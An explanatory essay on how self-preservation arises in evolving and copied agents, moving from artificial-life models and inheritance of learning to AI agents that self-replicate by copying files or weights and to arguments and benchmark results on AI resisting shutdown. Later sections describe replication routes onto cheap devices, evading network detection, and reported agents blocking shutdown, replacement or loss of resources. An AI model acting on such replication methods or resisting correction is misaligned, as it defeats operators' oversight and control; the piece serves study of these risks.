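An agent passed on its evaluation network and the action network it was born with, both subject to mutation, but nothing it had learned. (*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2024) simulates the contrasting case, in which parents pass on reward settings they have adjusted through experience.) Agents that gathered enough energy had offspring, and those that starved or met a predator died. No outside measure determined which agents reproduced.

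Ackley and Littman measured roughly how long populations lasted before going extinct. Populations that could both learn and evolve lasted longest. Those that could only learn lasted almost as long, and those that could only evolve died out much sooner. In this world, learning within a lifetime did more than evolution to keep a population going, even though each agent's learning died with it.

In early generations, the genes that made agents rate nearness to food as good varied little between agents, while the genes for approaching food in the initial action network varied more. In later generations, this pattern reversed. Ackley and Littman's explanation is that agents at first had to want food to learn to approach it. Once they approached it from birth, the evaluation mattered less and mutations in it did less harm. If the same happened with a danger, agents might end up avoiding it by reflex,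 without an evaluation that could help them learn about similar dangers.

Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed this effect or measured its strength. Batali and Grundy add that evaluation was unusually easy for these agents because their networks received direct readings of health and energy, the two quantities that determined which agents died and which reproduced. Animals have no comparable direct measure of their fitness and have to rely on signs such as hunger and pain.

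*Artificial Evolution* describes another experiment in this world. Ackley edited the genes of well-adapted agents so that they could use resources they had been missing. The edited agents did better individually than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley doubted that they would last more than 300 generations. This was an impression and was not measured, but it illustrates that improving individual agents can leave their type more vulnerable to extinction.

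### What an experienced agent is worth

The loss of learning at death also changes how much selection favours staying alive. In a hypothetical population, a novice makes 0.2 copies per period and an experienced agent makes 1.0, counting only copies that survive to the next period. Both types of agent survive each period with probability 0.8, and a novice that survives one period becomes experienced.

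If copies start as novices, let N be the number of novices and E the number of experienced agents. In the next period there will be

N′ = 0.2N + E

E′ = 0.8(N + E)

Once the proportions of N and E settle, both grow by the same factor λ, which satisfies λ² − λ − 0.64 = 0 and is about 1.44. If copies start experienced, every agent makes 1.0 copies, so λ = 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8.

If survival rises by 1 per cent, from 0.8 to 0.808, growth rises by about 0.66 per cent when copies start as novices, but by only 0.44 per cent when they start experienced.

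The difference arises partly because a population whose copies start as novices makes fewer copies, so survivors make up 55 per cent of the next period's population rather than 44 per cent. Each survivor is also worth more than a new copy, because it can make 1.0 copies straight away, while a new copy must first get through a period of making 0.2. One experienced agent contributes about as much in the long run as 1.55 novices. This is V in the earlier rule for when selection favours staying alive, so selection would favour giving up one lasting copy for any increase in survival above about 0.64. If copies start experienced, the increase would have to be above 1, which is impossible.

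In direct competition, the type that passes its learning on grows at 1.8, compared with 1.44 for the type whose learning is lost, and soon outnumbers it. The earlier comparison concerns only how strongly selection favours extra survival within each type, and it depends on the assumptions.

| Situation | Gain in growth from 1% more survival, if copies start as novices | The same, if copies start experienced |
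|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.66% | 0.44% |
| Crowding holds λ at 1 | 0.83% | 0.80% |
| Only experienced agents benefit from the protection | 0.37% | 0.44% |
| Experience is harmful: novices make 1.0 copies, experienced agents 0.2 | 0.38% | 0.80% |

The difference nearly vanishes in a crowded population, because survivors make up most of the next period's agents in either case. It reverses if agents have to learn how to protect themselves, since novices then gain nothing from the protection. It also reverses if experience makes agents worse at copying themselves, which could happen if the world changes and old habits no longer fit. An agent with outdated habits is worth less than a fresh copy that doesn't inherit them.

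### Learning and lifespan in humans and flies

The original example suggests that animals that learn their skills slowly should be under strong selection to live long, and humans fit this pattern. Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (2000), in *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution*, propose that human intelligence and long lives evolved together as our ancestors moved to nutrient-rich foods that were hard to obtain. Getting such food takes knowledge, skill and strength, which people need years to acquire. They produce little food during those years and make up for it by producing more as adults.

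Kaplan and Robson (2002), in *The emergence of humans*, extend this to the brain. Human brains are three to four times as large as those of chimpanzees and gorillas, and humans live about twice as long. Kaplan and Robson treat the large brain as an investment that uses resources early and brings benefits later, and that evolved as humans also came to use more energy to survive.

A longer life can also make learning more worthwhile. An agent that survives each period with probability 0.8 can expect four more periods in which to use what it has learned, compared with only one if the probability is 0.5. Some anthropologists think that humans evolved long lives and late maturity before large brains. If so, the need to learn would not explain why human lives first became longer.

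Humans are also an imperfect example of learning that dies with the agent, because parents teach their children. But even a skilled hunter's child goes through years of practice and low output, so experienced adults remain hard to replace.

Fruit flies are a harder case for the idea, because breeding experiments found a trade-off between learning and longevity in both directions. Burger, Kolss and colleagues (*Learning Ability and Longevity*, 2008) found that flies bred for better learning evolved shorter lives. In separate populations bred for long life, young flies were almost 40 per cent worse at learning to associate smells with outcomes, though this difference disappeared with age.

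The fly results concern how much better learning reduces survival. They don't contradict the calculation, which treats survival as independent of learning and measures only the benefit of extra survival. In the example, suppose that better learning lets experienced agents make 1.1 copies instead of 1.0 but reduces survival. Selection then favours the change only if survival stays above about 0.77 when copies start as novices, or above 0.7 when they start experienced. The loss of survival that better learning can offset is therefore smaller when learning dies with the agent.

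That may be part of why flies don't learn as well as they could. Burger and colleagues point out that breeders can greatly improve learning in animals from fruit flies to rats, so wild populations learn less well than they could, presumably because better learning has drawbacks for survival or reproduction.

It is unclear how general the trade-off is. In *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress*, flies that evolved on poor food survived better on it but learned less well. But the flies bred for better learning in Burger's experiment withstood drying out as well as ordinary flies did. In *No trade-off between learning ability and parasitoid resistance in Drosophila melanogaster*, Kolss, Kraaijeveld and colleagues found no conflict between learning and resistance to parasitoids, insects whose young feed on a living host and kill it. Better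 learning in flies seems to conflict with long life and with coping on poor food, but not with every trait that helps them survive.

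## Selection when learning is passed to copies

If agents pass what they have learned to their copies, a population can improve even when every agent leaves the same number of copies and there is therefore no selection. Each generation only has to add something to what it received and pass enough of it on.

### How learning builds up over generations

The Price equation splits the change in an average trait into a selection term and a transmission term. In the earlier example of cautious software agents, the parents' caution included what they had learned, so the transmission term was at best zero. It can be positive if we measure every agent when it is created, because a copy may start with more caution than its parent did.

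Suppose a design lets an agent avoid 20 per cent of hazards, and each agent learns to avoid a quarter of the hazards it couldn't avoid at the start. Every agent leaves exactly one copy, so the selection term is zero. Let z be the share of hazards an agent avoids at the start, and h the share of its learned caution that its copy receives. The copy then starts at

z′ = 0.2 + h[z + 0.25(1 − z) − 0.2]

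and the transmission term is z′ − z. The table follows a population that starts at 0.20.

| Share of learned caution that copies receive | After one generation | After ten generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Half | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Nine tenths | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| All | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

After ten generations with full inheritance, copies avoid nearly all hazards from the start. Without inheritance, copies keep starting at 0.20 until selection improves the design.

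Losses in copying limit the improvement. If copies receive half of the learned caution, an agent that starts at 0.36 learns enough to reach 0.52, but its copy starts back at 0.36. Even if only a tenth is lost, the improvement stops at 0.75.

As in the earlier example, selection can act at the same time on differences in what agents have learned and passed on. It is hard to tell from the outside which of the two terms is responsible for a change. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five singers in the previous generation. Songs became simpler and more predictable in all three versions of the simulation, and the graphs of average complexity looked almost identical. In the first version, selection favoured simple songs because their singers attracted more learners. In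 the second, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, singers of complicated songs attracted more learners, but forgetting outweighed this selection for complexity.

The same applies to self-preservation. A population of agents can grow more cautious without selection for caution, because each generation may be adding to the caution it inherited. A population can also become careless even though cautious agents leave the most copies, as happened in the earlier example when copies inherited too little.

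Nettle argues that biologists can usually ignore the transmission term for genes, because DNA is copied the same way whatever it encodes. Human learners, however, reconstruct what they saw and tend to change it in consistent directions. Copying a trained neural network is closer to genetics than to culture in this respect, since copying a file doesn't depend on its contents either. The systematic change comes from what the agent learns between copies.

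### Inheriting acquired traits

Biologists call inheritance Lamarckian when parents pass on traits they acquired during their lives. The name comes from the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who made such inheritance part of a theory of evolution in the early nineteenth century. Ackley and Littman, whose earlier model let evaluation evolve, tested the effects of Lamarckian inheritance in *A Case for Lamarckian Evolution* (1994). A seminar review by Rephael Tzadik describes the experiment.

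Each agent was a string of bits that encoded a way of dividing the points of a network into two groups. The task was to maximize the number of links between the groups. This was hard because the network had dense clusters with few links between them, which creates a huge number of suboptimal solutions that no small change can improve. Agents improved their own strings by trial and error and then mated. Offspring inherited the improved strings in the Lamarckian version and their parents' original strings in the Darwinian version.

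With 320 points, the Lamarckian population found the perfect solution after about 18,000 generations. The Darwinian population had not found it after 20,000, and was improving so slowly that ten times as many generations might not have been enough. With 768 points, the Lamarckian population also failed to find a perfect solution. Tzadik estimates from the published graph that the scores differed by only about 1.5 per cent after 10,000 generations, so the Darwinian population was close to a perfect solution without reaching it.

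The experiment favoured inherited learning partly because the string an agent improved was also the string it passed on. For an animal to pass on a skill it had learned by practice, some process would have to make the DNA changes that produce that skill. Ackley and Littman suspected that this difficulty is why nature lacks Lamarckian inheritance. Neural networks don't have this problem when an operator copies their weights, because learning changes the weights themselves.

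The other feature was geography, which kept the population varied for longer. If all agents quickly find the nearest good solution and pass it on, the population soon becomes uniform and stops improving. Ackley and Littman slowed this process by spreading the agents over a grid of 128 by 128 cells and letting them mate only within their cell, while one agent per cell moved to a nearby cell each generation. Different regions settled on different solutions, and better ones appeared along the borders. Without such barriers, Lamarckian search can do worse than search without inherited learning. Other researchers found problems on which it got stuck at an inferior solution, while a population that did not inherit its learning reached the best one through the Baldwin effect.

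The task in these experiments never changed. Takahiro Sasaki and Mario Tokoro studied a changing task in *Evolving Learnable Neural Networks Under Changing Environments* (1999). Their agents had small neural networks and learned to tell food from poison. Sasaki and Tokoro varied how much of the learned change in an agent's weights its offspring inherited, and they altered the rule that separated food from poison over the generations. Populations that inherited less were more stable when the rule changed and adapted better to the new one. The population that inherited none of its parents' learning did best. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the rule stayed the same, populations that inherited learning had done better.

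A likely reason is that a network trained on the old rule has to undo that training before it can learn the new one. When offspring start untrained, selection favours networks that are easy to train on whatever rule applies.

A simple comparison shows when inheritance pays. Suppose that learning a habit from scratch costs an agent c. A copy that inherits the habit avoids this cost. But with probability u conditions have changed, and the copy must then pay c to learn the new habit and an extra d to get rid of the old one. Inheriting is better on average if

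u(c + d) < c

If unlearning a habit reduces fitness twice as much as learning one, copies do better with the inherited habit only when conditions change in fewer than one generation in three. If unlearning doesn't reduce fitness, inheriting the habit is never worse than starting without it. Small networks probably have a high d because they store all their knowledge in the same few weights. An agent that keeps written notes may have a lower d, since it can delete a line. When following an outdated habit can kill, d is very large, and inheritance can do harm even if conditions rarely change.

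### Rogers' paradox

The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988) that selection can favour copying the knowledge of others without making the population any better off, even though copying saves the trouble of learning.

In Rogers' model, some agents learn for themselves how to behave under present conditions, which takes effort or involves risk. Others avoid that effort and risk by copying a random member of the previous generation. Conditions occasionally change, making the old behaviour wrong.

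Suppose an agent has a fitness of 2 if it behaves correctly and 1 if it doesn't. Learning lowers fitness by 0.3, so an agent that learns for itself always has a fitness of 1.7. Conditions change in one generation in ten, so the first copier in a population of learners behaves correctly nine times in ten. Its average fitness is therefore 1.9, and copying spreads.

As it spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose behaviour may be out of date. If copiers make up a share p of the population, the average probability q that a copier behaves correctly is

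q = 0.9(1 − p) / (1 − 0.9p)

Copying stops spreading when copiers do no better than learners, which happens when q is 0.7 and copiers make up about 74 per cent of the population. Both types then have an average fitness of 1.7, the same as before the first copier appeared. Average fitness would also end up unchanged with other numbers, because learners do equally well however many copiers there are, and copiers do only as well as learners once the two types are in balance.

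The weak point in Rogers' model is that copiers never check what they copy. Magnus Enquist, Kimmo Eriksson and Stefano Ghirlanda proposed in 2007 that an agent could copy first and learn for itself only if the copied behaviour worked badly. If everyone in the example did this and checking did not reduce fitness, only one agent in ten would lose fitness to learning, and average fitness would rise to 1.97. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* mentions a similar result from a tournament between learning strategies, where most of the winning strategies combined learning for oneself with copying successful agents.

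The paradox also depends on the assumption that any agent can discover the right behaviour alone. Where knowledge builds up over generations, as in the table above, an agent that doesn't inherit it can't catch up in one lifetime, and copying does raise average fitness.

An AI agent that starts with everything its predecessor learned and then keeps learning resembles the agent that Enquist and colleagues describe. An agent that inherits habits but can't learn does worse than Rogers' copiers, because once the environment changes, its whole lineage permanently behaves wrongly.

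Self-protective habits are unusually hard to check. An agent can keep guarding against a danger that has disappeared without anything going wrong, so it has no obvious reason to stop. If a new danger has made an old habit unsafe, the first sign of trouble may be fatal.

### Habits that spread beyond the lineage

Rogers' copiers learn from random members of the population. When agents instead learn only from their own parents, a habit reaches the next generation only if agents that have it reproduce.

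*Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* gives the standard terms. Transmission is vertical when parents pass a habit to their offspring, oblique when other adults pass it to the young, and horizontal when it passes between members of the same generation. A habit that makes those who have it leave fewer copies becomes rarer if transmission is only vertical, but it can still spread through oblique or horizontal transmission.

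Suppose a habit reduces the number of copies its bearers leave by a share s, and each bearer that results also persuades β unrelated agents per period to adopt it. While the habit is rare, the number of bearers multiplies, relative to everyone else, by (1 − s)(1 + β). The habit therefore spreads if

β > s / (1 − s)

A habit that reduces copying by 20 per cent can spread only if each agent that has it passes it to more than one new agent every four periods, or more than one every period if the habit halves copying. A message that persuades agents to spend half their budget reposting it could meet the second condition on a busy network, even though agents that obey it leave fewer copies.

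Human family size may be an example. A preference for few children can pass between friends, colleagues and teachers, so it can become common even if people who hold it have fewer descendants to teach. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes research on how the channels of transmission affect the spread of such ideas. There are competing economic explanations, and parents with fewer children can also invest more in each.

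Copies of the same agent may also learn from each other, for instance through a memory file that all of them can read. A harmful habit can then spread horizontally through the whole lineage within one generation. If the habit can't leave the lineage, selection between lineages can still remove it, because the lineage declines and lineages without the habit replace it. Selection between lineages can no longer do this once the habit can spread to unrelated agents, because the habit may then outlast any lineage it ruins.

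Learning from strangers also has advantages. A warning about a new danger can reach every agent at once, whereas vertical transmission passes it only to the copies of agents that survived. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* notes that the harmful traits non-vertical transmission keeps in circulation can become useful when conditions change.

### What a copied AI agent inherits

Most current AI agents have three parts. A language model supplies the reasoning, and its abilities are stored in its weights. A framework, which is ordinary software, sends text to the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's replies. A set of text files describes the agent's character and aims and contains its notes on what it has done. Someone who copies an agent may copy all three parts or only the text files.

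OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework, makes it possible to copy an agent by copying only its files. Anyone can download the framework, and the model usually runs on a company's servers, so one OpenClaw agent differs from another only in its files. These take up about 50 kilobytes, or perhaps a megabyte with a long history of notes, which a home connection can upload in about a second. The weights of a 500-billion-parameter model take up about a million megabytes. Some writers call an agent that spreads by copying its files a personality self-replicator.

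An agent that runs on a hosted model and keeps notes in files passes those notes to its copies. This inheritance is Lamarckian because the agent can edit the files itself. If a note about backing up files, avoiding a certain website or finding free computing power helps an agent survive, its copies start with that note. Selection can favour some notes, aims and choices of model over others, but it can't improve the hosted model or make the agent do anything the model refuses to do.

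The borrowed model is also the agent's main weakness. The agent has to pay for access or find it free, and the company can cut it off. If the company replaces the model, every agent that uses it changes on the same day, whatever its lineage. The main reason to think these agents could spread is that they are easy to copy. But each copy needs a server and access to a model, so money or the supply of free accounts would soon limit their numbers.

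An agent that takes its weights along doesn't need a provider, but it must move much more data and find hardware that can run the model. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes experts who consider the transfer the biggest practical obstacle for large models, since moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. Smaller models are easier to move but less capable.

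Agents can also inherit things that are not part of them. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* includes burrows, food stores and territories among the things that animal parents can pass on. The equivalents for a program would be a paid server, an account or money. A parent can give the same knowledge to a hundred copies, but it has to divide resources like these among them.

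### Tests of self-replication

Researchers have tested parts of this process, usually on machines set up for the purpose. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had copied themselves, one in 50 per cent of trials and the other in 90 per cent. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a critique of the study, accepts that the systems copied their weights and framework and adjusted when they hit errors, but says they fell short of the threshold for autonomous replication set by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own.

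In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues broke self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running for a long time. They tested five leading models on RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks. None of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time, but they succeeded on many components and were improving quickly.

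In a 2026 test, models tried to spread through a chain of deliberately vulnerable computers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts, but its weights are not public, so it installed Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A version of Qwen with 27 billion parameters copied itself in 33 per cent of attempts. Claude's success rate is a poor guide to how such a lineage would grow, because from the second generation onwards the lineage would depend on Qwen's abilities.

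In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether small models could spread among cheap household devices while carrying their own weights. They expect such a replicator to spread slowly, doubling in number every few days. Defenders would still struggle to stop it, since no single machine would control the rest.

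The team tested parts of the process separately. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The team also split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. It worked, but produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

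The test of the full cycle used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and were isolated from the internet. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

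The test was simpler than the real task in two ways. The machines lacked a normal security barrier, so the researchers treat the success rate as an upper bound. GLM-5.2 also ran on a separate server because it was too large for the machines it was spreading to. The copies therefore didn't inherit the abilities that had produced them, and neither did Claude's Qwen "offspring".

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, called the experiment "engineered to succeed" because the researchers' software had launched the programs and the programs had instructions to spread. This is a fair criticism of the test as evidence that models would spread of their own accord, but it does less to weaken the narrower claim that models can carry out the steps. Saxton (2026),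 in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes Zhou and Freeman themselves as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

A less prominent result bears more directly on inherited learning. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as high as 84 per cent in later ones. The 84 per cent is the best result, so the typical gain may have been smaller. Later copies had no advantage over the first in their weights, so the notes probably caused the rise. The rise doesn't require selection, since it would occur even if every model left the same number of copies. Selection may also have contributed if failed attempts left no useful notes.

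### Can copied models evolve?

Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that file copies are exact, so a model that spreads only by copying its weights produces identical offspring and can't evolve. Selection needs some other source of variation.

Hintze tested random mutation in tiny language models that wrote programs to copy their own weights with small random changes. The models competed at a simple game of catching some falling blocks and avoiding others. In 400 populations, followed for up to 5,000 generations, the surviving models improved only from 50 per cent correct to between 57 and 60 per cent on average. Most mutations that had any effect broke the copying program, and at the highest mutation rate most populations died out. In 12 populations, a mutation disabled the line of code that made the random changes. These models then copied themselves perfectly,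 so they had no defective offspring, but they also stopped evolving.

Another experiment tested teaching by training a child model with random initial weights on text generated by its parent, Qwen3-0.6B. Inheritance was partial, with the child recovering about a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing on standard tests after two days of computation on a powerful rented chip. The child copied the short program for making another child almost exactly, but among the facts tested, it retained more of those its parent predicted with the most confidence. A lesson about a rare danger could therefore be among the first to disappear from such a lineage.

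Inherited knowledge can decay even when copying is usually accurate. Hintze gave one lineage of small models 100 facts that had no effect on which models reproduced. After 300 generations, errors had altered 26 of the facts, and the models answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. An inherited precaution can decay in the same way while the danger it guards against is absent, because selection no longer removes copies that have lost it.

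The remaining option is to copy the weights exactly and then train the copy further on material that it also inherits and alters. Hintze calls this "Lamarckian self-modification" but did not test it. A simpler version is to copy the weights along with notes, and Zhou and Freeman's experiment suggests that notes can produce improvement without any change to the model. Copying the weights unchanged preserves the agent's general abilities, and the notes can change without breaking its ability to make copies.

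### What is lost when one instance is deleted

When operators delete one running instance of an agent, the loss depends on what exists elsewhere.

| What copies receive | What deleting one instance destroys | What survives in other copies |
|---|---|---|
| Character and memory files, with a hosted model | Notes written since the last copy, and the instance's server or account | Earlier notes; the provider still has the model |
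| Weights only | Everything the instance noted or remembered, and its place on the hardware | All the abilities from training |
| Weights and notes | Notes written since the last copy, and its place on the hardware | The abilities from training and all earlier notes |
| Training on the parent's output | Whatever the parent knew and failed to pass on | A weaker version of the parent |

Deleting the only instance of an agent ends its lineage in every case. If the agent runs on a hosted model, the deletion leaves the model intact, and anyone with a saved copy of the agent's files could start it again.

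Frequent backups therefore weaken selection for self-preservation. In the earlier calculation, an experienced agent was worth 1.55 new copies because new copies started as novices. If they start from a recent backup and make 0.9 copies in their first period rather than 0.2, the experienced agent is worth only about 1.06 new copies. An agent that saves its notes has already preserved most of its advantage over a new copy, so selection may favour regular saving over resource-intensive ways of staying alive.

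An instance's survival still matters, because a running agent also occupies hardware and can make more copies. How much it matters depends on the speed of copying. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers expect a replicator that carries its weights between household devices to need a day or more for each copy. Suppose its numbers double every three days, so λ is 1.26 per day, and 5 per cent of instances disappear daily. Survivors then contribute 0.95 of that 1.26, and new copies only 0.31. Survival matters much less for an agent that copies only text files, as long as servers and money are plentiful.

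Slow copying also makes a population vulnerable to removal. In this example, the population would shrink if defenders removed more than about 21 per cent of all instances, including new copies, each day. Stanciuc reports that internet providers might spot such a replicator because it would send large files between devices that rarely communicate. A variant that was harder to find or remove would therefore have a large advantage, even if its copies inherited every note and deleting one instance destroyed no knowledge.

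## Self-preservation that agents work out for themselves

An agent that can plan may protect itself even if none of its ancestors ever faced danger. It only has to notice that it can't finish what it is doing if somebody switches it off. It doesn't need selection for caution or inherited lessons about danger.

### The argument from goals

The best-known version of this argument concerns artificial intelligence. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with goals will try to prevent harm to themselves unless their designers take steps against it. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. Even if nobody has given the robot a fear of being turned off, it has a reason to stay on if it can predict the results of its actions, because it can't play chess while it is off.

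In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalised the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals will tend to share them. Self-preservation is Bostrom's first example.

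The argument needs four premises:

- The agent's goal depends on what happens in the future.
- The agent is more likely to achieve the goal if it keeps running.
- The agent recognises this.
- Protecting itself doesn't set the goal back by more than it helps.

Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to meet the third premise more often. The fourth is easy to overlook. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would help with most people's aims, yet few people try to become billionaires, because it isn't worth the time and the risk of failure.

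Let p₁ be the chance that the goal is achieved if the agent keeps running, and p₀ the chance if it stops. Suppose an act of self-protection raises the agent's chance of staying in operation by Δs, but uses time or resources that lower the chance of success by k. The act serves the goal when

Δs(p₁ − p₀) > k

This resembles the earlier rule for when selection favours staying alive, but with progress towards a goal in place of descendants. The table shows what an extra 0.2 chance of staying in operation is worth in hypothetical cases.

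| Situation | p₁ | p₀ | Gain before subtracting k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else can do the work well | 0.80 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| A successor would do almost as well | 0.80 | 0.78 | +0.004 |
| A successor would do better | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| The agent has finished its errand | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The goal is to be shut down | 0 | 1 | −0.20 |

In every row but the first, the inference either fails or gives a reason so weak that almost any drawback outweighs it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an extreme version of the third row, in which an AI destroys itself so that a more capable one with the same goals can take over. In Gallow's example of a short errand, an agent wants only to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has to survive until it gets back from the shop, but elaborate precautions would delay the milk.

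### How general is the inference?

Philosophers disagree about how often self-preservation would help an agent whose goals we know nothing about. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the thesis that it often would. Tarsney considers an agent whose goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured over any other. If the agent survives, it can do nothing, which gives the same result as being destroyed, or it can do something else. Survival therefore never leaves it with worse options, and for some goals leaves it with better ones.

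Suppose an agent can reach one outcome if it is shut down, and that outcome or nine others if it survives. Each of the ten is equally likely to be its favourite. Nine times in ten, the agent strictly prefers to survive. In the remaining case it is indifferent, because it can reach the same outcome by surviving and doing nothing. If it picks at random when indifferent, it chooses survival 95 per cent of the time overall.

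The argument assumes that survival has no drawbacks and that an idle machine affects the world in the same way as one that is switched off. Tarsney acknowledges that this is an idealisation. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and in those cases the argument often yields no prediction.

Gallow also draws goals at random, but allows an agent to care about how an outcome comes about, so surviving and doing nothing may be better or worse for it than being destroyed. In a single choice between two acts, random goals are equally likely to favour either. When more choices follow, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that keep more choices open, but this isn't always a bias towards staying alive. In one example, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Playing opens up more possible plans, so an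 agent with random goals is more likely to play.

Ordinary shutdown is closer to Tarsney's case, because an agent that is off has no further choices. But we can't learn much from either argument about an agent whose goals aren't random. Designers usually train a system to do particular things, so the important question is whether those things give it a reason to resist.

An agent may also have several goals, some of which count against resisting shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the usual inference leaves this out, since survival may help with one goal while conflicting with another, such as respect for what people want. A request to shut down can also change what the agent believes. Suppose it expects a benefit of 10 units from carrying on, with a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster that would mean a loss of 1,000. The expected value of carrying on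 is about 9 units. If the agent takes a request to stop as a sign that the chance of disaster is 5 per cent, the expected value falls to about −40.

Thorstad reports a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under its assumptions, an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it expects a better result from running, and will try to bring shutdown about if it expects a better result from stopping. But a warning will change an agent's mind only if the agent cares about the disaster. The chess robot would see the request only as a sign that somebody is about to interrupt its games. Thorstad replies that people who expect agents to be this indifferent need to argue for that separately.

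### What each generation can work out again

When agents cannot pass on what they learn, selection can produce an aversion to a new danger only through many deaths. An agent that reasons may avoid the danger the first time if it can recognise the threat, because its goal gives it a reason to. Omohundro similarly argues that evolution can act only against weaknesses that competitors are exploiting now, whereas a system that examines itself can look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet.

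If every copy of the chess robot starts with the same program and an empty memory, each can still work out for itself that it should stay on, so this conclusion doesn't have to pass from one generation to the next. The copies need only the goal and the ability to plan, or a design that reliably acquires both.

Deleting the agents that resist may therefore achieve very little, because replacements with the same design can reach the same conclusion. Selection against resistance can work only if the agents' designs differ in how readily they lead to that conclusion. Otherwise the operator has to change something that every copy receives, such as the goal.

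Inheriting the conclusion is still useful if agents are in danger before they reach it. Suppose an unprotected agent has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed in each period and needs three periods to work out that it should protect itself. About 27 per cent of agents will be destroyed before they do. Copies that inherit the conclusion avoid this loss, provided they can act on it straight away.

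An agent's reasoning can also lead it to protect something different from what selection favours protecting. Bostrom notes that software agents that can duplicate themselves may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, but more reason to preserve their final goals. An agent that reasons this way could accept being replaced by an unrelated program with the same goals, but resist being copied with altered goals. Selection would favour resisting the replacement and accepting the altered copying if the altered copies left more descendants that kept the trait under selection.

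### Tests with decisions about the agent itself

*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested how AI agents act when a person gives them a decision about their own future, such as whether to accept shutdown, hand work to a replacement or give up access to computing power. The benchmark defines self-preservation more broadly than avoiding destruction. An agent counts as self-preserving if it tries to stop, delay or undo a decision to shut it down, replace it, limit it or retrain it, whatever its reason.

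The team ran 15 models from six developers through 46 base scenarios and 96 variants. They used another language model to rate each agent's behaviour, and fixed rules to check from the record of its actions whether its user got the outcome they needed. Agents showed self-preservation in 26 per cent of the 6,944 runs. The rates ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both made by Google.

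Twelve of the base scenarios formed a controlled set, each with eight pressures towards self-preservation, such as the threat of permanent deletion or the absence of anyone else who could do the work. With all eight pressures high, agents showed self-preservation in 30 per cent of runs and blocked the needed outcome in 24 per cent. The researchers then lowered one pressure at a time. The figures below are approximate, because Zhang and colleagues report most of them as rounded changes.

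| Version of the 12 scenarios | Blocked the outcome | Resisted, citing its own fate | Resisted, citing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight pressures high | 24% | 10% | 12% |
| Restriction instead of deletion | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| Work covered without the agent | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| Better successor available | 19% | 9% | 9% |
| Consequences exaggerated into a disaster | 18% | 9% | 8% |

According to the argument from goals, an agent should resist less when the work will get done without it, and blocking did fall in that case, from 24 to 16 per cent. The agent should also resist less when a better successor is available, but the drop in blocking there was small enough to be due to chance.

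The reasons agents gave fit the argument less well. An agent that valued survival only as a means to its task should stop defending itself once the task is safe. When the work was covered, agents cited the task in half as many cases, but they cited their own fate as often as before. Agents may not state their real reasons, and they may have had aims beyond the assigned task. Still, concern for the task seems to explain only part of the behaviour.

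Zhang and colleagues also built pairs of scenarios in which the decision was the same but the consequences differed. When agents took a test that would decide whether they were deleted, 24 per cent of runs showed self-preservation, compared with 5 per cent when the result changed nothing. In another pair, a coding agent had to uninstall itself and delete its memory. It resisted in 10 per cent of runs, but in 54 per cent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Much of the apparent self-preservation in that case may be an attempt to protect the clinic.

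Agents resisted giving up access or computing power in 69 per cent of runs, more often than they resisted shutdown, which was near the middle of the range. The thesis would lead us to expect this, since resources are also on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. However, some types of decision had only two scenarios.

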